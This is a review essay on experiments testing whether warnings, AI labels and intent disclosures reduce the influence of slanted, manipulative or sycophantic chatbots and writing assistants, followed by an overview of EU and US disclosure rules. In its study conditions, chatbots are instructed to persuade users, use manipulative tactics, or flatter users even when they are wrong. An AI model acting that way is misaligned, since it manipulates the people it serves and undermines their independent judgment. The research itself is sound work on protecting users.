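General warnings tell people to be careful but give them no way to check what they're told. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested tools for checking information on 477 people who thought they were trying a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, gives the example of a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

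McVerry reports that people trusted a more conversational assistant more, because its style made them less likely to think of it as a mechanical system without human judgment. Some participants saw only the assistant's answer. Others also saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a button they could click to check the answer, or a button they had to click before continuing. The icon alone was not enough to counter the effect of the conversational style. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so.

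The required button is the better test, because people who choose to check may already have doubts. But the experiment concerned false claims rather than slant, and a one-sided answer can pass a fact-check. To reveal slant, a tool would have to show users the arguments the chatbot left out.

How well optional tools work also depends on people's habits. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people who searched for information with a chatbot kept relying on it even when they had fact-checking tools. Whether they checked its answers depended mainly on the person, with some always checking and others never doing so.

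## When a bias warning makes people reject accurate information

A warning that halves a chatbot's influence helps people if the chatbot is misleading them, but harms them if the chatbot is right and they are mistaken. Most of the warnings described so far were about chatbots that argued for one side of a dispute or pushed people toward a bad choice, so researchers could count any loss of influence as protection. DiGiuseppe and Robison instead had ChatGPT correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics. Telling people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party made the corrections less effective.

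### Measuring discernment

Discernment means resisting misleading influence while still accepting accurate information. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue that researchers who test remedies for false news should show people true headlines as well as false ones. Otherwise a remedy that makes people doubt everything will look like a success. Their measure is the gap between belief in true content and belief in false content, and a remedy works if it widens that gap. The same idea applies to warnings about chatbots:

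discernment gain = fall in misleading influence − fall in accurate influence

Suppose a misleading chatbot moves people 10 points toward a false belief, and an accurate one moves them 10 points toward a true belief. Researchers then try two warnings:

| | Shift with the misleading chatbot | Shift with the accurate chatbot | Discernment gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 | 10 | – |
| Blanket warning | 6 | 6 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
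| Selective warning | 6 | 9 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

The blanket and selective warnings both make people harder to persuade, and each has a protection rate of 40% against the misleading chatbot. Only the selective warning also makes people better at choosing what to accept.

A gain of zero can still mean a net loss, because people don't encounter misleading and accurate information equally often. Guay and colleagues point out that true news is far more common than false news. If someone discusses ten topics with chatbots and only one of the chatbots is misleading, the blanket warning prevents 4 points of misleading influence and 36 points of accurate influence. Even the selective warning prevents 9 points of accurate influence along with the 4 points of misleading influence. That may still be worthwhile if adopting a false belief is much worse than missing a true one. Guay and colleagues recommend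 that researchers decide how to weigh these two errors, and publish that decision, before collecting data.

They also recommend reporting the changes in misleading and accurate influence separately. A message that raised misleading influence by 2 points and accurate influence by 5 would have the same gain as the selective warning, even though the misleading chatbot would influence people more.

Many experiments test how warnings affect belief in misleading content but not in accurate content. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images, some with labels such as "AI-Generated" or "Manipulated". Every label made people believe the posts less. However, all of the posts were misleading, so the result doesn't show whether the labels would also make people believe accurate posts less.

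The lesson by Fan and colleagues reduced donations to a real charity as well as payments to a chatbot that named no cause, which allows a rough estimate of its effect on discernment. If donating to the charity counts as the good outcome, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.5 percentage points. With about 45 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 26 points either way, so the lesson could have made people considerably more or less discerning.

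Discernment is harder to measure for slant than for false news, because a contested question often has no agreed right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing questions on which the public disagrees but experts mostly agree.

### A warning that protected people from a correction

DiGiuseppe and Robison chose six such questions from economics. In December 2025 and January 2026 they recruited Americans online, and 93% of the first 2,414 held at least one of these misconceptions:

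- The federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household does.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

For each topic, people first chose between the misconception and the view most academic economists hold. They rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 to 4. All 2,144 people in the final sample had chosen at least one misconception and agreed with it at least moderately. Each person discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, for three rounds. The model received the person's answer and instructions to argue as persuasively as possible for the economists' consensus without making up evidence.

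Just before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

| Condition | What people saw |
|---|---|
| No message | A waiting screen |
| Undirected bias | A notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral, that companies work to reduce bias, and that ChatGPT's answers are not "definitive sources of truth" on contested issues |
| Light partisan message | A warning that ChatGPT's training data included a lot of material from the other party's side, which might subtly bias its answers |
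| Strong partisan message | A similar warning, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party and a photo of Altman with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi |

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a message, 0.93 after the light message and 0.86 after the strong one. The light message therefore reduced the correction by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%), and the strong message reduced it by 28% (16% to 40%). The true percentages may be somewhat larger because of regression to the mean.

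People who read the strong message were less likely to give up their misconception entirely. Of those people, 22.1% ended up either not agreeing with the misconception at all or siding with the economists, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no message. For every 1,000 people who read the strong message, about 120 kept some belief in a misconception they would otherwise have dropped.

The undirected message made almost no difference. People who read it moved 0.03 points less than people who read nothing (95% confidence interval about −0.15 to 0.20), so the message probably blocked no more than a sixth of the correction. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a similar result from a study of 508 people who read a chatbot's information on nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data did not significantly change how credible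 they found the information.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected notice mentioned diverse training data and efforts to reduce bias, and that reassurance may have cancelled out the caution. Another possible explanation is that an undirected message gives people no reason to think the bias works against them. But Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which told people that someone can prompt a model to manipulate them, reduced persuasion without naming a side.

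### How people resisted the correction

The partisan messages might have worked by making people stop paying attention, dismiss what ChatGPT wrote, or argue with it. To find out which, DiGiuseppe and Robison counted the words that participants typed and had a separate AI model compare the transcripts in pairs. It judged which person in each pair was more argumentative and, in another run, which was more dismissive. A statistical model turned about 30 comparisons per transcript into a score for each person, much as chess ratings summarize wins and losses.

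After the strong message, people wrote and argued more, and showed little sign of becoming dismissive or losing interest. People who saw the intent disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment reacted in much the same way, and there it seemed a healthy response to a campaign's chatbot. But people who are engaged enough to argue back can still be wrong.

Other results suggest that participants discounted ChatGPT as a source instead of checking its arguments for the slant that the message described. The partisan messages weakened the corrections whether or not a person's misconception fit their party. Some Republicans, for example, supported rent control, which Democrats more often favor. After reading that ChatGPT leaned left, they found it arguing against rent control. A careful reader might take that argument more seriously, since it runs against the supposed slant.

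Democrats also read that the model's training data leaned right, while Republicans read that the same model's data leaned left. The researchers used real facts and photos, and both descriptions may be partly true of such a large collection of text, but they can't both be right about the model's overall slant. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that research on the direction of AI bias is inconclusive. The messages' effect did not differ significantly between the two parties. Describing a chatbot as partisan can evidently weaken its influence whether or not its arguments have that slant.

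This makes such warnings easy to misuse. Someone who wants people to keep a false belief can tell them that the chatbot likely to correct it is biased toward the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison treat their messages as examples of attacks on an AI's credibility. Politicians already make such attacks. Trump has called AI "woke", and prominent Democrats have said that it can reproduce the biases in human data.

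The strong message also made people less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations, and less supportive of politicians using AI to learn about policy, by 0.24 standard deviations. If this reluctance lasts, people will have fewer conversations in which an AI could correct them, but the researchers measured it only once, right after a single session.

"Accurate" here means consistent with the consensus of academic economists, which the researchers left the model to infer. Some of the statements mix facts with priorities, such as whether the government should cut spending in hard times, so a person could understand the economics and still disagree. The experiment also didn't test ChatGPT arguing for the misconceptions, so it measured only one of the two effects needed to calculate a discernment gain. The partisan messages might have reduced a misleading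 chatbot's influence by 28% as well, or by much more.

### Partisan fact-checkers

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, studied chatbots that sometimes argued for the truth and sometimes, by accident, against it. They built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1, one with left-leaning news sources and instructions and the other with right-leaning ones. In their first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in true and false political headlines on a 5-point scale, then checked half of the headlines with each chatbot and rated them again. The experiment's instructions named typical news sources for each chatbot but did not call either liberal or conservative.

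When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points. The increase was smaller when the headline favored the other political side and the chatbot seemed politically distant. People accepted corrections of false headlines about equally well from chatbots they considered politically close or distant. Suspicion of the chatbot's politics therefore made people less receptive to accurate but unwelcome news, with no detectable benefit for false headlines.

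The evidence is weaker than in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, because the researchers asked participants about the chatbots' politics only after participants had used them. The pattern was also not significant in a second experiment, where participants chose their own chatbot and mostly picked one that shared their views.

People also followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong. If a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Wrong verdicts probably occurred on harder headlines, where people had less knowledge of their own to rely on. Still, these users needed a way to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, and the chatbot's politics was a poor indicator of which were correct.

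### Why unchanged trust does not show discernment

Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced persuasion without significantly lowering trust in generative AI. They take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted rather than causing blanket resistance, but note that researchers still need to test its effect on beneficial persuasion.

A question about trust in AI measures one overall judgment, while discernment depends on how people respond to accurate arguments and to misleading ones. In the invented example, people who read the blanket warning might resist the chatbot they are using whether it is right or wrong, and still say that they trust AI in general as much as before. People who read the selective warning might give the same answer, so the trust question would not distinguish between the two groups.

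A warning can also affect trust and influence differently. The flattery warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered trust in the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strong message lowered general trust in AI by only 0.10 standard deviations, yet it reduced the correction by more than a quarter.

A large fall in trust after a warning is hard to interpret. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using language models for health information. The messages lowered every kind of trust measured but did not significantly change people's confidence in their decisions. Lower trust would help someone who believes whatever a chatbot says about medicine, but it would harm someone who then ignores good advice.

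### Labels that lower belief in true statements

Research on AI labels gives more direct evidence, because several experiments included true statements. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed Americans 16 news headlines, half of them true and half false, some written by people and others by ChatGPT. Without labels, participants distinguished true headlines from false ones fairly well, rating the true ones 1.32 points more accurate on a 6-point scale.

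Labeling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, so the label did little to help participants tell them apart. Headlines by human writers also lost credibility when the researchers deliberately mislabeled them as AI-generated. Participants' trust in news and journalists did not change, even though they believed accurate headlines less.

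In another group, the researchers labeled only the false headlines, marking them as "false." The perceived accuracy of those headlines fell by 0.58 points, with no significant change for the true ones, so discernment improved by roughly 0.58 points. The labels helped because people could see which headlines to doubt, but someone had to check every headline first.

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, helps explain the doubt. People assumed that "AI-generated" meant an AI had written the whole article. The label had no detectable effect when the researchers explained that AI had only improved the style of a journalist's article, or that it had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. Some of the lost belief in true headlines therefore came from a misunderstanding that a clearer label could prevent.

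Labels can even make people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States whether they believed the claims in 24 social media posts, which paired true or false claims with real or AI-generated pictures. When the AI-generated pictures had labels, people rejected 84.9% of the false claims that came with them, up from 82.1% without labels. But they also believed fewer of the true claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures, and more of the false claims illustrated with real photographs. They seem to have treated the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that a claim was true.

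Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a measure called sensitivity to separate discernment from general caution. It is zero for someone who believes true and false claims equally often, and it grows as the difference widens. If someone goes from believing 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones to believing 57% and 27%, they have become more cautious, but their sensitivity stays at about 0.8. In the experiment, sensitivity fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. The fall is small and only just statistically significant, but an effective label should have raised sensitivity.

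AI labels may not help people recognize one-sided writing. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) had 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Some read a version that covered only the benefits, while others read one that covered benefits and costs. A notice that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a 5-point scale, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two versions.

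The notice didn't change support for basic income, though. A label can therefore make people rate an article as less accurate without making it less influential, and studies that measure only perceived accuracy may overstate how much a label reduces the influence of accurate information. Measuring how much people learn is a more practical test. Long (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,500 Americans saw real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. People learned less from the posts when they were told beforehand that AI had helped make them.

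General education can have the same side effect. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Afterwards, people held fewer false beliefs but were also more skeptical, including of accurate information. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, found that people already lean slightly toward judging online news false, and concluded that lessons about generative AI need careful design to avoid making this worse.

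Inoculation, which teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques before they encounter them, has a better record. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a meta-analysis in which inoculation improved discernment overall, though some exercises slightly lowered belief in ambiguous but real news. According to the statement, general skepticism may partly result from how researchers design their tests. If most items in a study are false, people may learn to answer "false" more often, which they would have less reason to do in everyday life. The briefing on manipulative tactics that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested is closer to inoculation than an AI label is, because it taught people what to look for in a message.

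## Why warnings failed in writing tasks and partly worked in conversations

No warning tested so far has protected people who write with a slanted assistant, but only one experiment has tested whether a warning protects their opinions. In conversations with chatbots, warnings have ranged from having no effect to removing most of the shift in users' opinions.

| Experiment | Task | What people learned | When | Protection rate |
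|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writing an essay with autocomplete | The AI is, or was, biased | Before writing, or just after | No detectable protection |
| Röttger and colleagues | Editing AI-written paragraphs | AI makes opinions seem more extreme | Before each decision | No reliable effect on editing; opinions not measured |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Policy conversation | The partner is an AI | Before and throughout | −4% |
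| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Policy conversation | The AI has instructions to persuade, and of what | Before and throughout | 50% |
| Orchinik and Rand | Political conversation | People can prompt models to persuade or manipulate | Before | Roughly 25% to 50% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Conversation correcting economic misconceptions | No AI is perfectly neutral | Before | Close to 0% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same | ChatGPT's training data favor the other party | Before | 23% (light message), 28% (strong message) |
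| Smith and colleagues | Asking for advice | Which manipulative tactic a reply uses | Under each such reply | 78% |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Planning a trip and researching a presentation | Which tactics to expect, or an alert naming one | Before, or during | 16% (not significant), or 25% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Choosing a book | The chatbot promotes some products | Before, and beside each product | 17% (not significant) |
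| Ibrahim and colleagues | Discussing a personal conflict | The AI may agree even when the user is wrong | Throughout | No reliable effect |

These rates are only roughly comparable. Salvi and colleagues subtracted the effect of a neutral chatbot, but the other studies didn't have one. The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment argued for the view of most economists, so "protection" there meant that users were less swayed by a correction.

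The writing and conversation experiments differed in more than the task. Writers received a general notice about bias, while most of the people who resisted a chatbot had learned something about its purpose or whose interests it was built to serve. The experiments also differed in size, in when the notices appeared, and in how they measured opinions. Each of these differences might explain the results, and research on persuasion from before chatbots helps assess them.

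### Forewarning and persuasion knowledge

Psychologists have been testing warnings about persuasion since at least 1961. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) combined 17 experiments in which researchers warned some people shortly before a message that argued against their views, then measured opinions after the message. On average, the warned people were 0.38 standard deviations further from the message's position than people who received the message without a warning (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.48).

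The warnings did not eliminate the messages' influence. In seven experiments with a suitable control group, people who got both the warning and the message still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who got neither. Four experiments report enough data to estimate a rough protection rate. The rate is 34% and 39% in two of them, close to the range for chatbots, but about 70% and well below zero in the other two.

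Warned people seem to resist by thinking before the message arrives. In three experiments, researchers distracted them with another task between the warning and the message, and the warning's effect disappeared. In three others, people wrote down their thoughts during that interval, and the effect was larger, at 0.64 standard deviations, though the increase could be due to chance. Two of those three come from Petty and Cacioppo (1977), *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion*. In that paper, the message pushed people away from its position when they knew its topic and position in advance and had listed their thoughts. They finished about three-quarters of a standard deviation further from that position than people who never received the message.

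Warnings also worked better when the topic had immediate consequences for people, such as an exam that their own class would have to take. They reduced agreement by 0.92 standard deviations on these topics, compared with an average effect of 0.01 on others.

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) offer an account of how people recognize persuasion. From years of dealing with advertisers, salespeople and relatives, people learn what persuaders want and how they try to get it. Once people recognize an attempt, they interpret its parts differently. For example, a compliment that would be pleasant from a friend seems like a sales technique when it comes from a car dealer. A customer can recognize the technique and still want the car. Orchinik and Rand based their warning on this theory, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used it to explain why an AI label should have less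 effect than a disclosure of intent.

Both lines of research assume that someone is about to deliver a message and that the recipient can think about it. These assumptions fit a conversation with a persuasive chatbot well but fit autocomplete poorly.

### When the user produces the words

In a conversation, the assistant presents its argument separately and the user can reply, whereas in co-writing the assistant's arguments go into the text the user is writing. If this difference explains the results, warnings should protect people in conversations and fail in writing tasks, however the warnings are worded.

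The chat transcripts fit this explanation. People who saw the intent disclosure voiced disagreement about twice as often as the others, and people who read the strong partisan message argued more with ChatGPT. Writers can reject a suggestion, but they don't usually argue with it. Writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed judged each suggested sentence by whether they agreed with it, but an essay can be one-sided even if its writer agrees with every sentence. A writer who takes a warning seriously may check each sentence more strictly without ever asking which arguments are missing.

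Writing an essay also takes attention, which may leave a warned writer with little to spare for thinking of objections. The distraction experiments also suggest this, although their distraction ended when the message began. Nobody has tested whether warnings protect writers better when the writing is easier.

Writing one side of a case can also change the writer's own mind, which psychologists call self-persuasion. Williams-Ceci mentioned three possible explanations to Dolan, and each has different implications for warnings. Suppose a woman who mildly supports fracking writes about it with an assistant that opposes it, and her essay ends up being mostly about polluted water.

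One possible explanation for the change in opinion is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against one's beliefs. A writer who notices that the essay doesn't match her opinion may change the opinion to relieve the discomfort. If so, a warning should help, because she could attribute the mismatch to the assistant's bias instead.

Under self-perception theory, she feels no discomfort. She was never sure what she thought about fracking, so when she answers the survey, she infers her opinion from what she wrote, much as a stranger reading the essay would. A warning or a debrief should also help here, provided she then attributes the points about water to the assistant.

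In biased scanning, writing the essay brings arguments about water to a participant's mind, and they are still the first she thinks of when she answers the survey. Knowing that the assistant was biased doesn't make her think of the arguments about jobs or energy prices that she never considered.

Of the three explanations, biased scanning best fits the failure of both the warning and the debrief. Dissonance looks the least likely, because several writers interviewed by Bhat and colleagues accepted suggestions when they saw no conflict with their beliefs. Self-perception is harder to rule out. In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote most of their sentences without help, so a writer could know that the assistant was biased and still regard the essay as her own. Writers in the later study who accepted no suggestions, but whose opinions shifted anyway, had even more reason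 to regard their essays as their own.

These explanations imply different remedies. If writers infer their opinions from their essays, highlighting the words that came from the assistant might help. But if they remember only one side's arguments, they need to see the other side's, which highlighting won't provide.

The difference between writing and conversation can't fully explain these results, because some notices, such as the undirected bias message and the banners about flattery, have failed in conversations too.

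### A biased tool or an opponent

The notice in the writing experiment described a bias, while the notice that halved a chatbot's influence described instructions to change the user's mind. This difference may matter more than the task, because a bias can be accidental, while instructions to persuade are aimed at the reader. If the notice's content matters most, disclosing an intent to persuade would protect writers about as well as it protects people in a conversation, and a vague notice about bias would fail in both settings.

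DiGiuseppe and Robison's results with an undirected message support the second half of that prediction. Nobody has tested the first half, which would require telling writers that an assistant had instructions to persuade them.

The evidence conflicts on whether a warning works better when it names the side the model will take. Orchinik and Rand added the chatbot's position to their general warning, and it made no detectable difference. But in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the messages that named a party worked significantly better than the one that named none.

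One way to reconcile these results is that people resist a model's influence when a notice gives them reason to expect an opponent. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did this without naming a side, by mentioning that models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate. The partisan messages did it by linking ChatGPT to the other party. The undirected message gave people no such reason. If this explanation is right, naming the direction of a model's slant helps only when it reveals an opponent.

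The older experiments fit this reading. Wood and Quinn found nearly the same resistance whether the warning mentioned only an intent to persuade (0.45 standard deviations), only the topic and position of the message (0.42), or all three (0.39). People could infer from any of these warnings that someone was about to argue against their views. The two weakest results with chatbots also fit, though less clearly, because a chatbot that flatters people seems to be on their side and a bookseller's recommendation may lead to a good book.

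This explanation deserves some suspicion because it fits so many results after the fact, and other details fit it less well. If people were resisting the other party, the strongest partisans should have resisted most, but DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people with more and less trust in AI. Personal stakes don't seem necessary for a warning to work. The intent disclosure worked on policy proposals the researchers had assigned at random, whereas the older warnings did almost nothing when a topic had no immediate consequences for the reader. Perhaps having to reply to a chatbot makes people think about topics they would otherwise ignore.

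### When and where the notice appeared

Williams-Ceci suspects that notices have to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work. This would explain why a single warning failed when it came before the writing task, and why tags under individual replies removed 78% of a manipulative chatbot's influence. The intent disclosure also stayed on screen in a banner throughout the conversation.

But a notice doesn't have to stay visible to work. Orchinik and Rand showed their warnings once, before the conversation, as did DiGiuseppe and Robison, and the warnings still reduced the shift in both cases. Visibility also doesn't guarantee that a warning works. The banners about flattery stayed up throughout, and Röttger and colleagues made writers acknowledge a pop-up immediately before each decision, but neither approach had a reliable effect.

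It is also unlikely that the warning failed in the writing experiment because people forgot it. In the 2023 experiment with a similar assistant, people finished their posts in about four minutes. In the older research, a gap of two to ten minutes between warning and message strengthened resistance when people cared about the topic. Wood and Quinn think people used the time to prepare their defenses.

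A notice beside a suggestion may also help because it can be specific. It can mark the phrase to check, whereas a warning at the start leaves the user to find it. If the slant consists of omissions, there may be no such phrase. The effects of timing and content are hard to separate in the existing experiments because the notices that appeared at the right moment were often also the most informative.

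The debrief comes after the essay is finished, so it can prompt people to correct their opinions but not to resist the model's influence while writing. The table includes no debrief after a conversation, so the debrief's failure may not be specific to writing tasks.

### Precision, models and samples

Chance alone could explain why a warning about bias appeared to fail with a writing assistant and work with a chatbot. By the rough calculation given earlier, the null result of the writing experiment is compatible with a warning that removes up to about a third of the shift. The 23% and 28% reductions from the partisan messages are both within that range.

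Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between the writing experiment and the intent disclosure. The 50% lies well outside that range, and the difference remains statistically significant after allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates. But both the task and the content of the notice differed between the two.

DiGiuseppe and Robison could also detect a modest benefit more easily, because ChatGPT moved their control group by 84% of a standard deviation. A large shift makes it easier to see whether a warning has removed a quarter of it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's conversation experiment lacked this advantage, because their chatbot moved unwarned people by about an eighth of the scale, roughly as much as the writing assistant did in the essays on standardized tests.

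Differences between models probably matter less. The writing assistant ran on GPT-4 and DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot on GPT-4.1, and warnings also worked against the newer Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6-terra. Nationality doesn't explain the difference either, since warnings have worked with both American and British participants. Ballot and colleagues suggest that public attitudes toward AI may have changed between experiments. If people have become warier, the same warning might protect writers better today.

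### What it takes to correct an unwanted influence

People can avoid an argument's influence by resisting it as they encounter it or by correcting for it afterward. A debrief can only help with correction, because it comes after the argument. According to Wilson and Brekke (1994), in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*, successful correction requires people to be aware of the unwanted influence, be motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their response.

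A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high meets all of these conditions, but an essay written with a slanted assistant meets few.

| Condition | Scale that reads 2 kg heavy | Essay written with a slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The owner has checked the scale against a known weight | Most writers find the suggestions balanced, unless a notice persuades them otherwise |
| Motivation | The owner wants the true weight | The new opinion feels like the writer's own, so there seems to be nothing to undo |
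| Direction and size | Always 2 kg too high | The writer may not know the direction, and the size differs from person to person |
| Ability | Subtract 2 | The writer has no record of an uninfluenced opinion to return to |

A general warning at most makes users aware that the model could influence their opinions. If the warning also names the model's side, they know the direction of that influence. Even if a notice gave the average size of the effect, individual writers could not use it to correct their opinions accurately.

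Suppose five writers shift by 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 points, an average of 0.5, and each then moves their answer back by 0.5. The group's average is now back where it started, so a study would report a protection rate of 100%. But only two of the five have returned to their original opinion. The two who had not shifted are now half a point off in the opposite direction, and the fifth is still a full point from where they started.

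Experiments on other biases show how unreliable such corrections are. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Wilson and Brekke review studies that drew people's attention to a biasing influence. Awareness removed the bias in some studies, but in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. For example, people who have been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. But if they realize that kindness is on their minds for an arbitrary reason, they often rate the stranger as less kind than if they had never thought about it. If a warning about a slanted model caused the same overcorrection, the protection rate would be above 100%.

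These conditions explain well why the debrief failed, but not why the intent disclosure halved a chatbot's influence, since the disclosure didn't include the size of the effect. People who talk with a chatbot don't need to know the size if they can reject its arguments one at a time, before the arguments change their views.

The difference may also come partly from when people gave their first opinion. In the conversation experiments by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Orchinik and Rand, and DiGiuseppe and Robison, they gave it in the same session as their last one, usually minutes earlier, so someone who had become suspicious of the chatbot could repeat the earlier answer. In the writing experiment, people had given their first answer weeks before and had time to forget it. The 2023 experiment suggests that trying to remember it would not have helped them much, because the assistant also shifted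 what people recalled having thought. If the timing matters, warnings would protect everyday users less than they protected people in the conversation experiments, because everyday users don't write down their opinions before opening a chatbot.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The existing results can't settle the question, because no experiment has given the same warnings to people who write and people who converse. An experiment to test this would randomly assign each person a task (writing with autocomplete or talking with a chatbot) and a model (slanted or neutral). It would also randomly assign each person to see no notice, the bias warning from the writing experiment, or an intent disclosure that names the model's side. All 12 groups would have the same topics, underlying model and opinion questions.

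The explanations predict different protection rates:

| If the main cause is | Bias warning, writing | Bias warning, conversation | Intent disclosure, writing | Intent disclosure, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | None | Some | None | About half |
| The content of the notice | Little | Little | About half | About half |
| Imprecision in the writing experiment | About a quarter | About a quarter | About half | About half |

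The third column is the most informative because nobody has tried intent disclosures with writers. These disclosures would have to be true, as they were for the chatbot, so the researchers would have to instruct the assistant to change writers' minds.

Keeping the slant equal across tasks is the hardest part. A chatbot can make ten arguments in the time a writing assistant takes to suggest three, and it can respond to objections. The researchers could draw all arguments from a fixed list and pair each writer with someone in the conversation group. The chatbot would then raise only the arguments that the paired writer had seen. This chatbot would be less persuasive than an unrestricted one, but the number or quality of arguments could no longer explain why a warning protected one group more than the other.

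The groups with a neutral model are necessary because a warning can move opinions by itself. Wood and Quinn also reviewed 20 experiments that measured opinions after the warning but before any message. People had already moved 0.37 standard deviations toward the position they expected to hear, possibly to avoid looking gullible later. The movement largely disappeared when researchers said the message was canceled.

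The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the slant shifts unwarned people by half a standard deviation in both tasks, and the intent disclosure halves the shift in conversation but does nothing in writing. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 500 people in each of the six groups that use the slanted model, or 3,000 people, plus the neutral groups. If the disclosure removed only a quarter of the shift in conversation, each group would need about 2,000.

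Researchers could test the remaining explanations in two ways. They could ask everyone for an opinion weeks beforehand, then ask a random half again just before they start. If warnings protected only that half, those people were probably repeating their earlier answers. Researchers could also show the warning once to some people and beside every suggestion or reply to others, with identical wording, to separate the effect of its timing from that of its content.

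Another group could talk with the slanted chatbot and then write an essay alone before answering the final questions. If the intent disclosure protected people who only talked but not those who also wrote, writing the essay would be the likely reason it failed, since both groups would have had the same conversation and chance to argue back.

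## How the disclosures that laws and products require differ from those that worked

The notices that most reduced a chatbot's influence disclosed that it had instructions to persuade people, or marked its manipulative replies as they appeared. None of the main rules in the European Union or the United States requires either kind of notice. The closest is a draft US policy that would push companies to tell customers when a model puts some other aim ahead of accuracy.

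| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who gets the information | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Applies since August 2, 2026 | People who use a chatbot | That they are dealing with an AI |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Applies to political advertisements, not chatbots | People who see an advertisement | That it is a political advertisement, who sponsored it and, in some cases, why they are seeing it |
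| US purchasing memo M-26-04 | Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies | Federal agencies that buy language models | How the vendor built and tested the model |
| FTC policy statement | Draft | Consumers | That the company gives some objective priority over accuracy |

### European rules on chatbots and political advertisements

Article 50 requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't prescribe a design. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modeled their AI label on this rule, and it had no measurable effect on persuasion. A company can therefore comply while its chatbot remains as persuasive as before. The rule may still help against bots that pose as people. The British experiment also doesn't show whether labels are useful in social media feeds, where readers may not know who or what produced a post.

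The EU's political advertising regulation requires more. Advertisers must identify a political advertisement as one and name its sponsor. If they used personal data to choose who sees it, they must also explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. A campaign that buys a banner supporting a congestion charge must put its name on the banner. If the same campaign runs a chatbot with instructions to win support for the charge, Article 50 requires only that users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest adding a chatbot's intent and instructions to the AI label.

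However, naming a sponsor might not be enough. Everyone in the experiment knew that a campaign was behind the conversation, yet the group that saw no notice still moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's side. The experiment had no group that was unaware of the campaign, so it can't show how much this information helped, but substantial influence clearly remained for the intent disclosure to remove.

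### What US agencies must ask of vendors

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers only the language models that the government buys. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for contractors, the order requires these models to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes prioritizing historical accuracy and scientific inquiry.

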